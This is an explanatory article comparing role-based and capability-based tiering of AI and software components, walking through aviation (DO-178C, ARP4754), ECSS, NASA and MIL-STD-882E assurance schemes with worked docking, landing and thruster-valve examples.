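# Tiering AI Components by Architectural Role Rather Than by Model Capability

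## What does it mean to tier an AI component by its role?

Role-based tiering grades each AI component of a system by the job it does, the harm that would follow if it did that job badly, and anything that could stop its mistakes from causing that harm. The grade determines how much work developers must put into building and checking the component. Aircraft and spacecraft engineers have graded ordinary software along these lines for decades, and some are now extending the practice to machine learning. The main alternative for AI is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards, regardless of what the model is used for.

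A component here is a part of a larger system that engineers can draw a boundary around, typically a trained model plus the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. A function is something the system needs done, such as steering or holding cabin pressure. A component can serve several functions, and a function can depend on several components.

### One model in two positions

Suppose a spacecraft carries two copies of the same image-recognition model. One sorts photographs and picks the few worth sending home in the limited radio time available. The other estimates the distance to a second craft from camera images during docking. The docking example resembles a real case in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance that the European Space Agency wrote with national agencies and industry. The handbook describes a rendezvous mission that relies on image recognition to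 judge distance, and rates a collision with the target as catastrophic. The photograph sorter is invented, but the handbook draws much the same contrast with data compression, where a wrong output does so little harm that there is no need to consider putting a person in the loop.

The two copies have identical weights and the same accuracy on any test set, so a capability threshold would treat them alike. Yet scientists lose only a picture of a crater if the sorter errs, whereas they lose the spacecraft if the distance estimator errs by enough at the wrong moment.

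Aviation has precise terms for that difference. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. That covers malfunction as well as loss, so the docking model fails if it returns a wrong distance or none at all. The computer scientist Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction is often the more serious of the two. A failure condition is the effect on the whole aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the conditions outside. In the docking example, overestimating the range by five metres is a failure, and striking the target is a failure condition it could cause. The phase matters because a five-metre error is harmless when the target is ten kilometres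 away, and ECSS points out that a docking safeguard may only need to operate close in.

Severity is how bad a failure condition is on a fixed scale. The FAA's scale has five classes. A condition with no safety effect might inconvenience passengers. A minor one slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's work, and a major one reduces the margins significantly. A hazardous one may leave the crew unable to do their tasks reliably, or may kill or seriously injure a small number of people. A catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Space engineers also count damage to the mission, so the photograph sorter may not rank lowest on their scale. On a probe built to take pictures, a sorter that threw away the good ones for a year could count as major mission degradation.

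### The four steps

Tiering by role starts with a list of the system's functions and the components that serve them. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment and wants it done early in the design, based on what the system does rather than how it is built. This suits AI because the function "estimate distance to target" is the same whether a neural network or a laser rangefinder performs it. NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives five criteria for deciding which components matter. A component is safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage once a hazard has occurred, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. None of these criteria concerns how sophisticated the software is. Three cover protective software, so a crude alarm can be safety-critical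 even if an elaborate scheduling program is not.

Next the assessors rate the worst effect of each way a function can fail. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes prompts for finding those ways: the output never comes, comes when it isn't wanted, comes early, comes late, or has the wrong value. The direction of an error can change the rating. ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander whose model estimates the distance to the surface so that the engines can fire in time. Firing too early burns extra fuel, which a large enough margin can absorb, but firing too late crashes the lander, so the crash determines the grade. DASA, the Australian defence aviation authority, ties its levels to the worst *credible* failure condition, and assessors may disagree about what is credible. They also have to consider failures in combination, because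 the FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major alone can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

The third step gives credit for isolation, which combines partitioning and containment. Partitioning prevents one component from disturbing another's memory, timing or resources. Containment uses a monitor, a backup or a procedure to prevent a component's wrong output from causing harm. Rushby's account of older aircraft shows why a system needs both. The autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could not stop the flight management system from calculating or communicating, but it could still send it bad data.

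For the docking model, ECSS describes containment by a Kalman filter, a classical algorithm that tracks the craft's position from its known motion and past measurements. The filter gives a range in which the distance should fall. When the model's estimate leaves that range, an alarm lets the craft fall back on its other sensors or steer clear. A collision is still catastrophic, but one wrong estimate is no longer enough to cause it, so the model can be given a lower criticality, the grade based on the severity of a component's failures and the containment around it. (Reliability engineers, and ECSS in its passage on failure analysis, also use the word for a different quantity, severity combined with probability.) Under the European space categories, a software safeguard takes on the stricter grade that the model would otherwise have had.

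Tiering a component by its role depends largely on its authority, meaning what it can change in the world or in other components without further approval. A distance estimate that a filter can reject carries less authority than one that goes straight to the thrusters. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard, makes authority an explicit input. In the passage reproduced by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, assessors combine the potential severity with the degree of control the software exercises over the hardware to determine the required rigour.

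Last, the assessors assign that rigour as an assurance level, which is the amount of development and checking work that a given criticality demands. Avionics standards write it as a letter from A to E. For safety-critical components at NASA, for example, assurance staff confirm that tests cover 100% of the code and that a standard measure of branching complexity stays at 15 or below. If a component misses either mark, the developers must supply a risk assessment explaining why. The photograph sorter would be exempt from nearly all of this. Its team would still want it to choose well, but they could mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test it.

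The image-recognition model's tier therefore depends on its position in the system. The FAA applies this reasoning fully and certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Rushby explains that experience has taught regulators that many hazards arise from unanticipated interactions among supposedly separate systems. Role is not always the only input, though. NASA also sorts software into broader classes based on its complexity and the size of the agency's investment, as well as how it is used and how much people depend on it.

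### Why a tier is not a probability

An assurance level determines how much work developers must do to show that software is correct. This work consists of reviews, traceable requirements and tests, and higher levels require more of it. An assurance level is easy to misread as a failure rate because the FAA also wants each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Rushby describes the conundrum of how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate.

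Engineers can rarely measure the rate directly. Hardware parts wear out at rates that can be observed across many units, whereas a software mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. The Department of Defense's standard therefore states that software reliability cannot be estimated in the same way as hardware reliability. Exhaustive testing would establish a system's reliability, but the FAA considers it impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems.

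Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, goes through the idea of perfection. Software is perfect if it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so on any given demand:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Industries rely on different factors. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second is typically below one in a thousand. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so it relies entirely on the first. Assurance work lowers the first factor by making a hidden fault less likely. In that sense a higher assurance level does affect the probability of failure, but only through a belief about the software's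 perfection that nobody has measured.

Rushby doubted that the belief was well calibrated. From the record of incidents, he guessed that recent aircraft software failed about once every ten million hours, or more often. He thought the strictest level might reduce the chance of imperfection only to one in ten thousand, with extensive testing of whole aircraft providing the rest of the reliability.

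The argument is even harder to make for a trained model. An image recogniser routinely gets some images wrong, so nobody can plausibly claim it is perfect. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components and no agreed way of demonstrating their assurance. A strict tier for the docking model therefore sets how much evidence its developers should gather, but nobody can convert it into a number of collisions per thousand dockings.

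### The rival idea

Role-based tiering plausibly misses some harms, because it assumes that a component does harm through the job it was given. A model installed to summarise email may also be able to find exploitable flaws in software, and it could do so for anyone who manages to prompt or steal it. An assessor listing the functions of an email summariser would have little reason to include attacks on other computers. On this view, the danger depends on what the model can do, wherever it is used, and safeguards should too. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, covers both kinds of tiering. Many commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect safety or rights. Some suggested that highly capable models might need certification before release and disclosures to government, and an executive order of the time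 already required such disclosures for certain models more capable than any yet released. The safety frameworks of AI companies also mostly tier by capability. NTIA favoured obligations in proportion to both risk and capability. The image recogniser is an easy case for grading by role because its one narrow ability threatens nobody outside that role.

### Four tests of a workable method

With either kind of tiering method, competent assessors who look at the same system should agree on its tier. The FAA says that a functional hazard assessment requires experienced engineering judgement and early coordination with the certifying authority, so the written rules alone are not enough to determine the answer. Aviation assessors also have a long run of comparable cases, which AI assessors lack, because passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar, as Rushby observes, and change in generations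 10 or 20 years apart.

The strict tiers should also contain the parts whose failures would do the most harm, and the extra work should make those failures rarer. Aviation's record looks good but is hard to interpret. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He credited this partly to the companies' experience, caution and safety culture, and concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the guidelines work, or why.

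A component's tier also has to be revised when its role changes. The FAA expects applicants to update the hazard assessment as the design develops, and NASA has its assurance staff look for newly safety-critical components at every milestone. These routines catch changes that go through a design review, but they can miss changes in how people use a component. If navigators began routinely planning approaches from the photographs the sorter selects, the sorter's old tier would be wrong even though nobody had changed the model.

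Outsiders should also be able to check the result. NASA asks for "objective evidence", such as signed reviews, dated meeting notes and a trace from each hazard to the software requirements meant to control it. In the American arrangement that Rushby describes, engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the checking. He grants that this looks like a conflict of interest, but adds that insiders may know the system better than any outsider could. Role is harder for outsiders to check than capability, because they need the design of everything around the model rather than access to the model alone.

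## How do avionics standards set a component's assurance level?

For airliners, three industry documents turn the four steps into a procedure. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761 covers methods of safety analysis, and DO-178C covers software. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), regulation sets the safety objectives, engineers use ARP4754 and ARP4761 to work down from aircraft functions to individual systems, and DO-178C applies once a piece of software has an assurance level. The FAA accepts these documents as one route to approval and will consider others.

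The current edition of ARP4754 is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide, ARP4754B keeps the general principles for assigning assurance levels, but the detailed rules have moved to the new edition of ARP4761. SAE International published its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* in 2026, so parts of the standard evidently needed explaining.

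### From a function to a severity class

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* summarises a worked example from ARP4761. Assessors list an aircraft's functions, such as controlling its thrust, flight path and cabin environment. They divide "control aircraft on the ground" into smaller functions, including slowing down. Then they ask how slowing down can go wrong. The aircraft might lose some or all of its ability to decelerate.

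Each of those outcomes needs a severity class. When assigning one, the FAA lets assessors consider another system that does a similar job, or a crew that can recognise the failure and respond in time. It makes sense to rate announced and unannounced losses separately, because a crew that learns of a brake failure an hour before landing can still choose a longer runway. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace sound design.

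The severity class determines both how improbable the failure condition must be and what level the software starts at. The table combines the FAA's limits with the DO-178C requirements that Umer (2025) lists for each level in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*.

| Worst failure condition | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | How far tests must reach into the code |
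|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D | 26 | No measurement |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none | No measurement |

The figure of one in a billion comes from some rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators were writing rules for Concorde. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left an allowance of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave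 each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under this approach have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure as a target accident rate, and it may accept a calculated value up to three times higher. But an acceptable calculated value is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

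A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is calculated to be. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The loss of two computers that share a power supply can therefore count as a single failure, as can the failure of two programs that contain the same mistake.

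### What a higher level adds

ARP4754 assigns development assurance levels to functions and then to items, which are the individual pieces of software and hardware. The function level governs the work on a function's requirements, while the item level governs how developers build an item. For software, the item level is the same as the DO-178C level, as Fenn and colleagues explain.

DO-178C sets objectives that developers must show they have met. Umer describes objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, version control and quality assurance. Developers break high-level requirements into detailed ones, write code for those, and keep records that let an auditor trace each requirement to its code and tests, and back again. The standard lets developers choose their development method.

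The number of objectives rises most between Level D and Level C, from 26 to 62. Level A has only two more than Level B, but it requires more thorough testing of the code's logic. Suppose a landing program should start the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 50 feet and the height reading is valid. Level C requires every statement to run in at least one test, so a single test with both conditions true is enough to cover the statement that starts the flare. Level B also requires a test in which the flare does not start, which could be one with both conditions false. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself.

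Now suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement says "and". The program still flares when both conditions are true and does nothing when both are false, so the tests for Levels C and B could pass. At Level A, the testers also have to try a low aircraft with an invalid height reading. The program flares when it should not, and they find the mistake.

Level D software needs reviews and tests, but developers don't have to measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Level E software is exempt from the verification objectives, although its developers still have to justify the classification to the certifying authority. Assurance levels are mainly for parts that are too complicated to test completely, so some simple parts don't need one even when they are critical. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that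 complete testing and analysis of a valve or similar device can give as much confidence as Level A.

### How architecture lowers a level

A component may receive a lower level than the severity class suggests if its failure would not be enough to cause the harm. Engineers start by identifying the functional failure set, which is the group of functions or items whose faults lead to the failure condition. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, set out the allocation rule while a committee was drafting the 2010 revision of ARP4754. If the set has only one member, that member takes the full level. For a catastrophic failure condition with two or more independent members, developers can choose between two allocations:

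- one member at Level A, and the others no lower than Level C
- two members at Level B, and the others no lower than Level C

A member must keep a higher level if the effects of its own failure require one. For a catastrophic condition, at least one member must be at Level A or two at Level B, however many others are at Level C. For a hazardous condition, at least one must be at Level B or two at Level C, and none may be below Level D. Fenn and colleagues cite the published 2010 revision for the same split between Levels A and C. In one arrangement, a complex component at Level C works with a simple monitor at Level A.

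The rule depends on independence, and Beland distinguishes two kinds that count. Functional independence means the members have different functions and requirements, so one wrong requirement cannot cause errors in all of them. Design independence means they have different designs, which protects against a shared programming mistake or a fault in a shared design tool. Putting two boxes in different parts of the aircraft protects them from being damaged by the same fire, but it does not lower their assurance level.

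A system may have one kind of independence without the other. If two teams write different programs from the same requirements, one or both programs can be assigned a level below A, but the function stays at Level A because a wrong requirement would affect both programs. If two functions have different requirements but use a common item, that item takes the level required for the worst failure condition.

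Reviewers of the draft worried that developers might apply the rule repeatedly, splitting a Level A function into two at Level B, then each of those into two at Level C, until four Level C programs protected the aircraft. Beland, who called this arithmetic "DALgebra" after the initials of development assurance level, answered that the text forbade it. However many times developers divide the function, the result has to satisfy the rule for the original failure condition. He also warned that two Level B items do not easily make a Level A function, because developers still have to do the work of combining them at Level A.

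### Landing guidance with one channel and with two

In a conventional system that guides an airliner to touchdown in fog, assessors might rate a loss of guidance as major if a warning sounds, because the crew can climb away and try again. Wrong guidance that nobody notices is catastrophic, because the aircraft could hit the ground short of the runway. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly rates an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic in a notional hazard analysis, and assigns it Level A and a limit of one in a billion per approach. The limit is per approach because the FAA does not let applicants average a danger that exists only during landing over hours of cruising.

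The designers also cannot argue that fog is rare, because the FAA normally has them assume a probability of 1 that an aircraft designed to land in very low visibility will meet those conditions. Beland describes a provision that allows lower levels for systems that protect against unlikely external events, such as sudden changes in wind, but the provision excludes planned operations such as automatic landings.

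In the single-channel version, one radio receiver and one altimeter feed one computer, which runs one program. An error in that program alone could make the guidance wrong, so the program needs Level A. Even then the design is unacceptable, because a damaged chip could also produce wrong guidance, and the rule against single failures prohibits that however unlikely it is.

The designers might add a second computer that runs a copy of the program, and a comparator that disconnects the guidance and warns the crew when the two outputs differ. This protects against a chip failure in one computer, but it does not lower the program's assurance level. Any mistake in the program would be in both copies, so they would produce the same wrong answer and the comparator would not detect the error.

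In the two-channel version, separate teams write different programs for different processors, and each channel has its own receiver and altimeter. Suppose that the hardware in each channel produces wrong guidance once in 100,000 approaches. If these failures are independent, both channels will be wrong on the same approach about once in 10 billion:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is within the limit. The designers cannot do the same multiplication for programming mistakes because they do not know the rates, so they use the allocation rule. The rule lets them develop one program at Level A and the other at Level C, or both at Level B.

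The comparator needs a level too. If the program flying the aircraft is wrong and the comparator fails to detect the disagreement, the wrong guidance reaches the aircraft, so those two parts form a separate failure set. If both programs are at Level B, the comparator has to be at least at Level B. If a Level A program flies the aircraft and a Level C program only checks it, the comparator can be at Level C. If the roles are reversed, the comparator has to be at Level A.

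Splitting the levels does not necessarily save work. One Level A program, copied to two computers, must meet 71 objectives, while two Level B programs must meet 69 each, or 138 in all. The split is more attractive when designers want to use a component too complicated to develop at Level A and can put a simpler Level A component beside it.

### What partitioning permits

Aircraft designers often run several functions on one computer and rely on partitioning to keep them apart. The FAA lists partitioning among the techniques that can help establish independence. Fenn and colleagues note that the original edition of ARP4754 included partitioned design among its recommended patterns.

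With effective partitioning, a Level D program that records maintenance data can run beside the Level A landing program. Without partitioning, the recorder could overwrite the landing program's memory or use up its processor time. The recorder could then cause a catastrophic failure, so its developers would have to bring it up to Level A even though its job is trivial.

The processor and the software that enforces the partitions are shared, so they can affect everything on the computer. Under the allocation rule, they take the level of the worst failure condition they could cause. Beland also advises care when independent functions depend on the same commercially available computer or network design, because a flaw in that design could affect them all.

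Even with partitioning, the designers could not run both landing channels on one computer and treat them as fully independent, because a failure of the processor or its power supply would stop both. Partitioning also does not protect a program from a wrong value that another program legitimately sends it, as in Rushby's autopilot example.

### Do the levels make aircraft safer?

The main evidence for avionics standards is the accident record. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat a claim from earlier literature that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. Rushby reported much the same in 2011. Given the enormous number of flights this covers, software that often failed dangerously would probably have caused a crash by now.

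However, the claim applies only to software that fails. Software can meet its requirements exactly and still contribute to a crash, so the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents do not count against the claim. In the landing example, the requirement to flare at 50 feet might assume that the ground before the runway is flat. If an airport stands at the edge of a plateau, the altimeter measures height above the valley below, which is misleading until the last moment. A program could meet all 71 objectives and still flare too late, because its developers derive their tests from the same requirement.

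The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* reports on talks between the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities that ended in 2025. It explains that a certified aircraft can contain mistakes in requirements, design or implementation that have no effect until particular conditions expose them. The developers' checks missed these mistakes probably because the developers did not anticipate those conditions. The authorities had repeatedly discussed whether development assurance is enough on its own, or whether the architecture should also be able to tolerate such mistakes. The most difficult cases involved electronic flight controls. The report sets out a common method for assessing how well a design tolerates mistakes that affect several parts at once.

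Critics can also object that levels prescribe effort instead of results. The aviation industry does not fully agree about what a level means. When EASA proposed to describe the level as part of a safety objective, Airbus rejected the idea as "brand new", and Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between the level and the probability of failure. An individual commenter said that assigning a level is not meant to reduce the probability of failures. EASA replied that a requirement such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, but withdrew the proposed text because it was controversial. Beland had complained years earlier that people often improperly linked levels to probabilities.

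Umer compares two similar aerospace projects, one run in short cycles and the other in a traditional sequence of stages. The short-cycle project met the objectives for Level A with less than half the defect density of the other. The comparison covers only one pair of projects, and defects that developers find and fix are not failures in flight. Still, it suggests that results can vary a great deal with the development method, even when the required level is the same.

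The FAA has explored a more direct approach. Delseny and colleagues describe its Overarching Properties initiative, which began in 2016. Applicants would show that they had defined the right behaviour, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything extra is harmless. The first property addresses wrong requirements directly, but Delseny and colleagues consider all three too abstract to serve as a complete certification method.

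Controlled comparisons between levels are lacking. In an ideal experiment, many teams would build the same function, some at Level A and some at Level C, and researchers would count the dangerous failures in service. Such failures are so rare that this would take far too long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Ordinary service records cannot easily replace the experiment. Critical functions tend to have backups and better-prepared crews as well as higher software levels, so if they cause few accidents, it is hard to tell which precaution was responsible.

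Defenders can reply that assurance levels were never meant to work alone. An FAA report on development assurance for software and electronic hardware states that the existing standards have been shown to meet current safety needs. In its guidance, the FAA attributes this record to the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical analysis. It also expects developers to check that requirements are complete and correct, so wrong requirements are a weakness in how people carry out the process, not a gap in the process itself. Nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so regulators need another basis for deciding how much checking is enough, and severity at least directs most of the effort to the software that could kill people.

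This is a reasonable defence of the whole arrangement, and the accident record supports it. It is much less helpful for choosing between Level A and Level B for a particular component, because nobody has measured how many dangerous mistakes the extra work for Level A removes.

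## How do space standards give credit for containing a failure?

The European standard *Software product assurance* (ECSS, 2025), which covers the software of spacecraft, launchers and their ground equipment, lowers a program's grade by one step if something else would adequately limit the damage when the program fails. This safeguard, called a compensating provision, can be hardware, another program or a procedure that operators follow. Avionics engineers instead lower an assurance level by spreading a failure condition over independent parts.

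### From severity to software category

Analysts start with the functions of the whole system and grade each one by the worst consequence of its failure. Ansys, which sells engineering software, notes that ECSS uses the same severity categories for safety and for dependability, so harm to people and harm to the mission share one scale:

- Category I, catastrophic: a death, a permanently disabling injury or a comparable loss, such as that of a crewed craft
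- Category II, critical: the loss of the mission, or an injury that disables someone temporarily
- Category III, major: serious degradation of the mission
- Category IV, minor or negligible: slight degradation, or anything less

Space standards grade functions with Roman numerals and software with letters. A program's letter depends on the most critical function it serves and on whether a compensating provision exists.

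| Most critical function | Software with no provision | Software with an adequate provision | Software used as the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, catastrophic | A | B | A |
| II, critical | B | C | B |
| III, major | C | D | C |
| IV, minor or negligible | D | already lowest | no entry |

A provision counts only if it meets conditions in ECSS's separate dependability and safety standards. One adequate provision is enough for the whole step, and adding two more brings no further credit.

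The ECSS rule is stricter than the avionics allocation in two ways. An avionics team can protect a catastrophic function with two independent Level B programs, whereas ECSS requires Category A for a program that serves as the safeguard. Avionics also lets a program drop from Level A to Level C if its partner is Level A, while ECSS never lowers a program by more than one step. Developers cannot lower the safeguard's grade by adding a second safeguard behind it, because the ECSS table has no reduced grade for software that serves as a safeguard.

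### A thruster valve with and without a cut-off

For example, a conventional program with no machine learning might control the fuel valve of an engine on a cargo craft approaching a crewed space station. Until the last few metres, the craft coasts on a path that would miss the station, so if the valve stayed shut, only the docking attempt would fail. A valve that stayed open could let the engine push the craft into the station and kill the crew. Controlling the valve is therefore a Category I function.

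In the first design, nothing else can stop the fuel. The controller is in Category A.

In the second design, engineers add another valve upstream and a timer circuit with no software. The timer closes the upstream valve when the engine has burned for two seconds longer than the longest planned burn. If the timer meets ECSS's conditions, the controller drops to Category B. The timer gets no category because the table covers only software, so hardware engineers have to show that it works. They would need to check, for example, that the controller cannot reset the timer. Otherwise the fault that holds the first valve open might also keep restarting the count, and the upstream valve would never close.

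In the third design, a small program on its own processor replaces the timer circuit. It reads the fuel pressure and closes the upstream valve after the same time limit. The controller is again in Category B, but the cut-off program is in Category A. The craft still depends on a Category A program, and now carries a Category B program as well.

An operator with an abort button could earn the controller the same reduction as the timer, because ECSS's table gives an adequate procedure the same credit as hardware. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, instead ranks procedures and training among the least effective ways to reduce risk, below warning devices and engineered safeguards. It advises against relying on them alone when the hazard is catastrophic or critical.

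### Why the criticality moves to the safeguard

With a cut-off in place, a collision requires two failures:

P(collision) ≤ P(controller holds the valve open) × P(cut-off fails, given that the controller has failed)

Engineers can rarely measure either factor for software, but the formula explains the rule. They accept a lower grade for the controller because they expect the second factor to be small. If the developers wrote the cut-off carelessly, that factor might be close to 1, and the craft would be about as dangerous as one with a lower-grade controller and no safeguard. So if the cut-off is the reason for relaxing the controller's grade, it has to meet the strict grade itself.

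As in avionics, the arrangement is most useful when the strictly graded part is the simpler one. The controller may have to time short pulses from a dozen engines and correct for fuel temperature, while the cut-off applies one rule.

The reduction also depends on partitioning, as it does in avionics. Under ECSS rules, if developers cannot prevent one component from causing failures in a more critical one, all the components involved take the highest category among them. A controller that could overwrite its cut-off's memory would therefore return to Category A. To avoid this, ECSS suggests separate hardware, isolated software processes or a ban on shared memory. ECSS (2017) added the rule in a revision that implemented a task force's findings on classifying software.

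Under the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), launch vehicle developers should test a partition to the standard appropriate for the most critical function on the shared hardware.

### How much work does one step save?

For a catastrophic function, moving from Category A to Category B reduces the requirements less than it might seem. ECSS lists which clauses of its software assurance standard apply to each category, and the entries for A and B are identical. Adding a cut-off to the thruster controller would therefore not remove any of those clauses.

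The step from B to C removes three clauses and part of a fourth. One of these requires a third party to verify the software independently, although for Categories A and B the customer can accept a separate team in the same company. The step from C to D removes about 40 clauses and weakens many others. For instance, developers of Category D software don't have to run formal unit tests or analyse which of their components are critical. ECSS counts Categories A, B and C as critical software, so a program that moves from C to D no longer counts as critical.

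In this standard, then, a safeguard saves the most work on a Category III function, whose failure would degrade the mission without ending it. This seems sensible, since wrongly trusting a safeguard does the least harm there. However, ECSS (2025) scales its companion standard on software engineering by the same categories, so moving from Category A to B may matter more in that standard. Suppliers also choose some of the protective measures for critical software, from options such as inspecting all the source code, and they could choose more of them for Category A.

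### NASA grades the mission

NASA assigns software to one of six classes, mostly according to the kind of project it belongs to:

- Class A: software needed for human spaceflight
- Class B: software needed to operate uncrewed spacecraft or achieve their main objectives, and software that controls large aircraft unique to NASA
- Class C: mission support, secondary instruments, smaller aircraft, major research facilities and small satellites such as CubeSats
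- Class D: basic science and engineering tools
- Class E: design concepts and small research programs
- Class F: business and general office computing

The valve controller on the cargo craft would plausibly be in Class A, because NASA lists rendezvous and docking among its examples for human spaceflight. A similar controller would be in Class B on an uncrewed probe, since that class lists propulsion as an example, and in Class C on a CubeSat. Adding a cut-off does not change any of these classes. Lower classes have fewer and less rigorous requirements, so a CubeSat team has less to do than a probe team even if the code is the same.

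Each piece of software gets two labels: a class and a separate yes-or-no decision on whether it is safety-critical. The controller near the station is safety-critical because it controls a function that could cause a hazard, and so is a cut-off program, because it mitigates a hazard. NASA asks analysts to consider independent means of protection when they define the hazard, but the safety-critical label has no intermediate value, so a protected controller cannot earn partial credit. Safety-critical software must also be in Class D or higher, so a team cannot avoid safety work by calling a flight program a design experiment.

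NASA's class letters do not match those in other schemes. Its Class D includes aircraft software that avionics engineers would put at Level D or E, and its Class B has no fixed relation to ECSS's Category B.

### The military standard grades authority

Under the FAA's launch guidance, companies seeking a licence to fly rockets or bring spacecraft back to Earth must grade each safety-related computing system by the severity of the hazards it affects and its degree of control over them. The FAA defines control as the software's importance in the chain of events that causes or prevents a hazard, so companies must grade safeguards as well as the systems they guard.

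One accepted way of grading control uses five categories that the FAA reproduces from *MIL-STD-882E*:

- Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing else can detect a failure and safely intervene.
- Semi-autonomous software also has control, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. This category includes displays that an operator must respond to immediately to avoid an accident.
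- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that another person or system has to complete, and several independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. It also includes safety-critical information with similar protection.
- Influential software supplies information for decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Software with no safety impact neither controls safety-related hardware nor provides safety-related information.

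Software can rank high in authority even if it has no direct connection to the hardware. An engine-temperature display, for example, can rank as high as a program that moves a valve if the crew has to act on the display immediately.

The military standard crosses these categories with severity to produce a software criticality index, on which 1 is the strictest:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
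|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These values come from the 2012 issue. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current edition, with amendments.

For software at index 1, the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the analysis of the code, and index 3 also omits the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. A project manager can decline to fund the tasks, but must then prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. The standard sets that risk at "high" for index 1 and "serious" for index 2, regardless of the manager's own view of the software.

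Projects can assign a strict index without doing the work it requires. Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, told a defence engineering conference that projects often stop their analysis once they have assigned the index. They label some requirements as safety requirements and test those, which at best meets the demands of index 3. Whitford is one consultant and gave no figures, but the mistake is easy to make with any tiering method, because assigning a label takes less effort than doing the work that should follow.

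For a catastrophic hazard, the thruster controller without a cut-off is autonomous and has an index of 1. Adding one cut-off that has time to act makes it semi-autonomous, but its index stays at 1. It reaches index 2 only if it qualifies as redundant and fault-tolerant. A single safeguard changes the index only when the hazard is critical.

### One valve, several grades

In the comparison below, a valve failure on the cargo craft could kill the station's crew. On the probe and the CubeSat, the same failure harms nobody but destroys the craft and ends the mission.

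| Craft and safeguard | ECSS category | NASA class | Military index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo craft, none | A | A | 1 |
| Cargo craft, one hardware cut-off | B | A | 1 |
| Cargo craft, redundant and fault-tolerant design | B | A | 2 |
| $300 million probe, none | B | B | 1 |
| $300 million probe, one hardware cut-off | C | B | 1 |
| $500,000 CubeSat, none | B | C | 3 |

Only ECSS gives the probe's controller credit for its cut-off. The military standard counts a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, in the same class as a death, so the expensive probe gets the strictest index with or without the cut-off. The military standard rates the loss of the CubeSat as marginal. ECSS, read literally, puts the unprotected probe and the CubeSat in the same category because each would lose its whole mission. The FAA would have assessors adapt the military severity scale to cover harm to the public.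 Its example leaves out financial loss, so that scale would not count a failure that destroyed the probe far from Earth.

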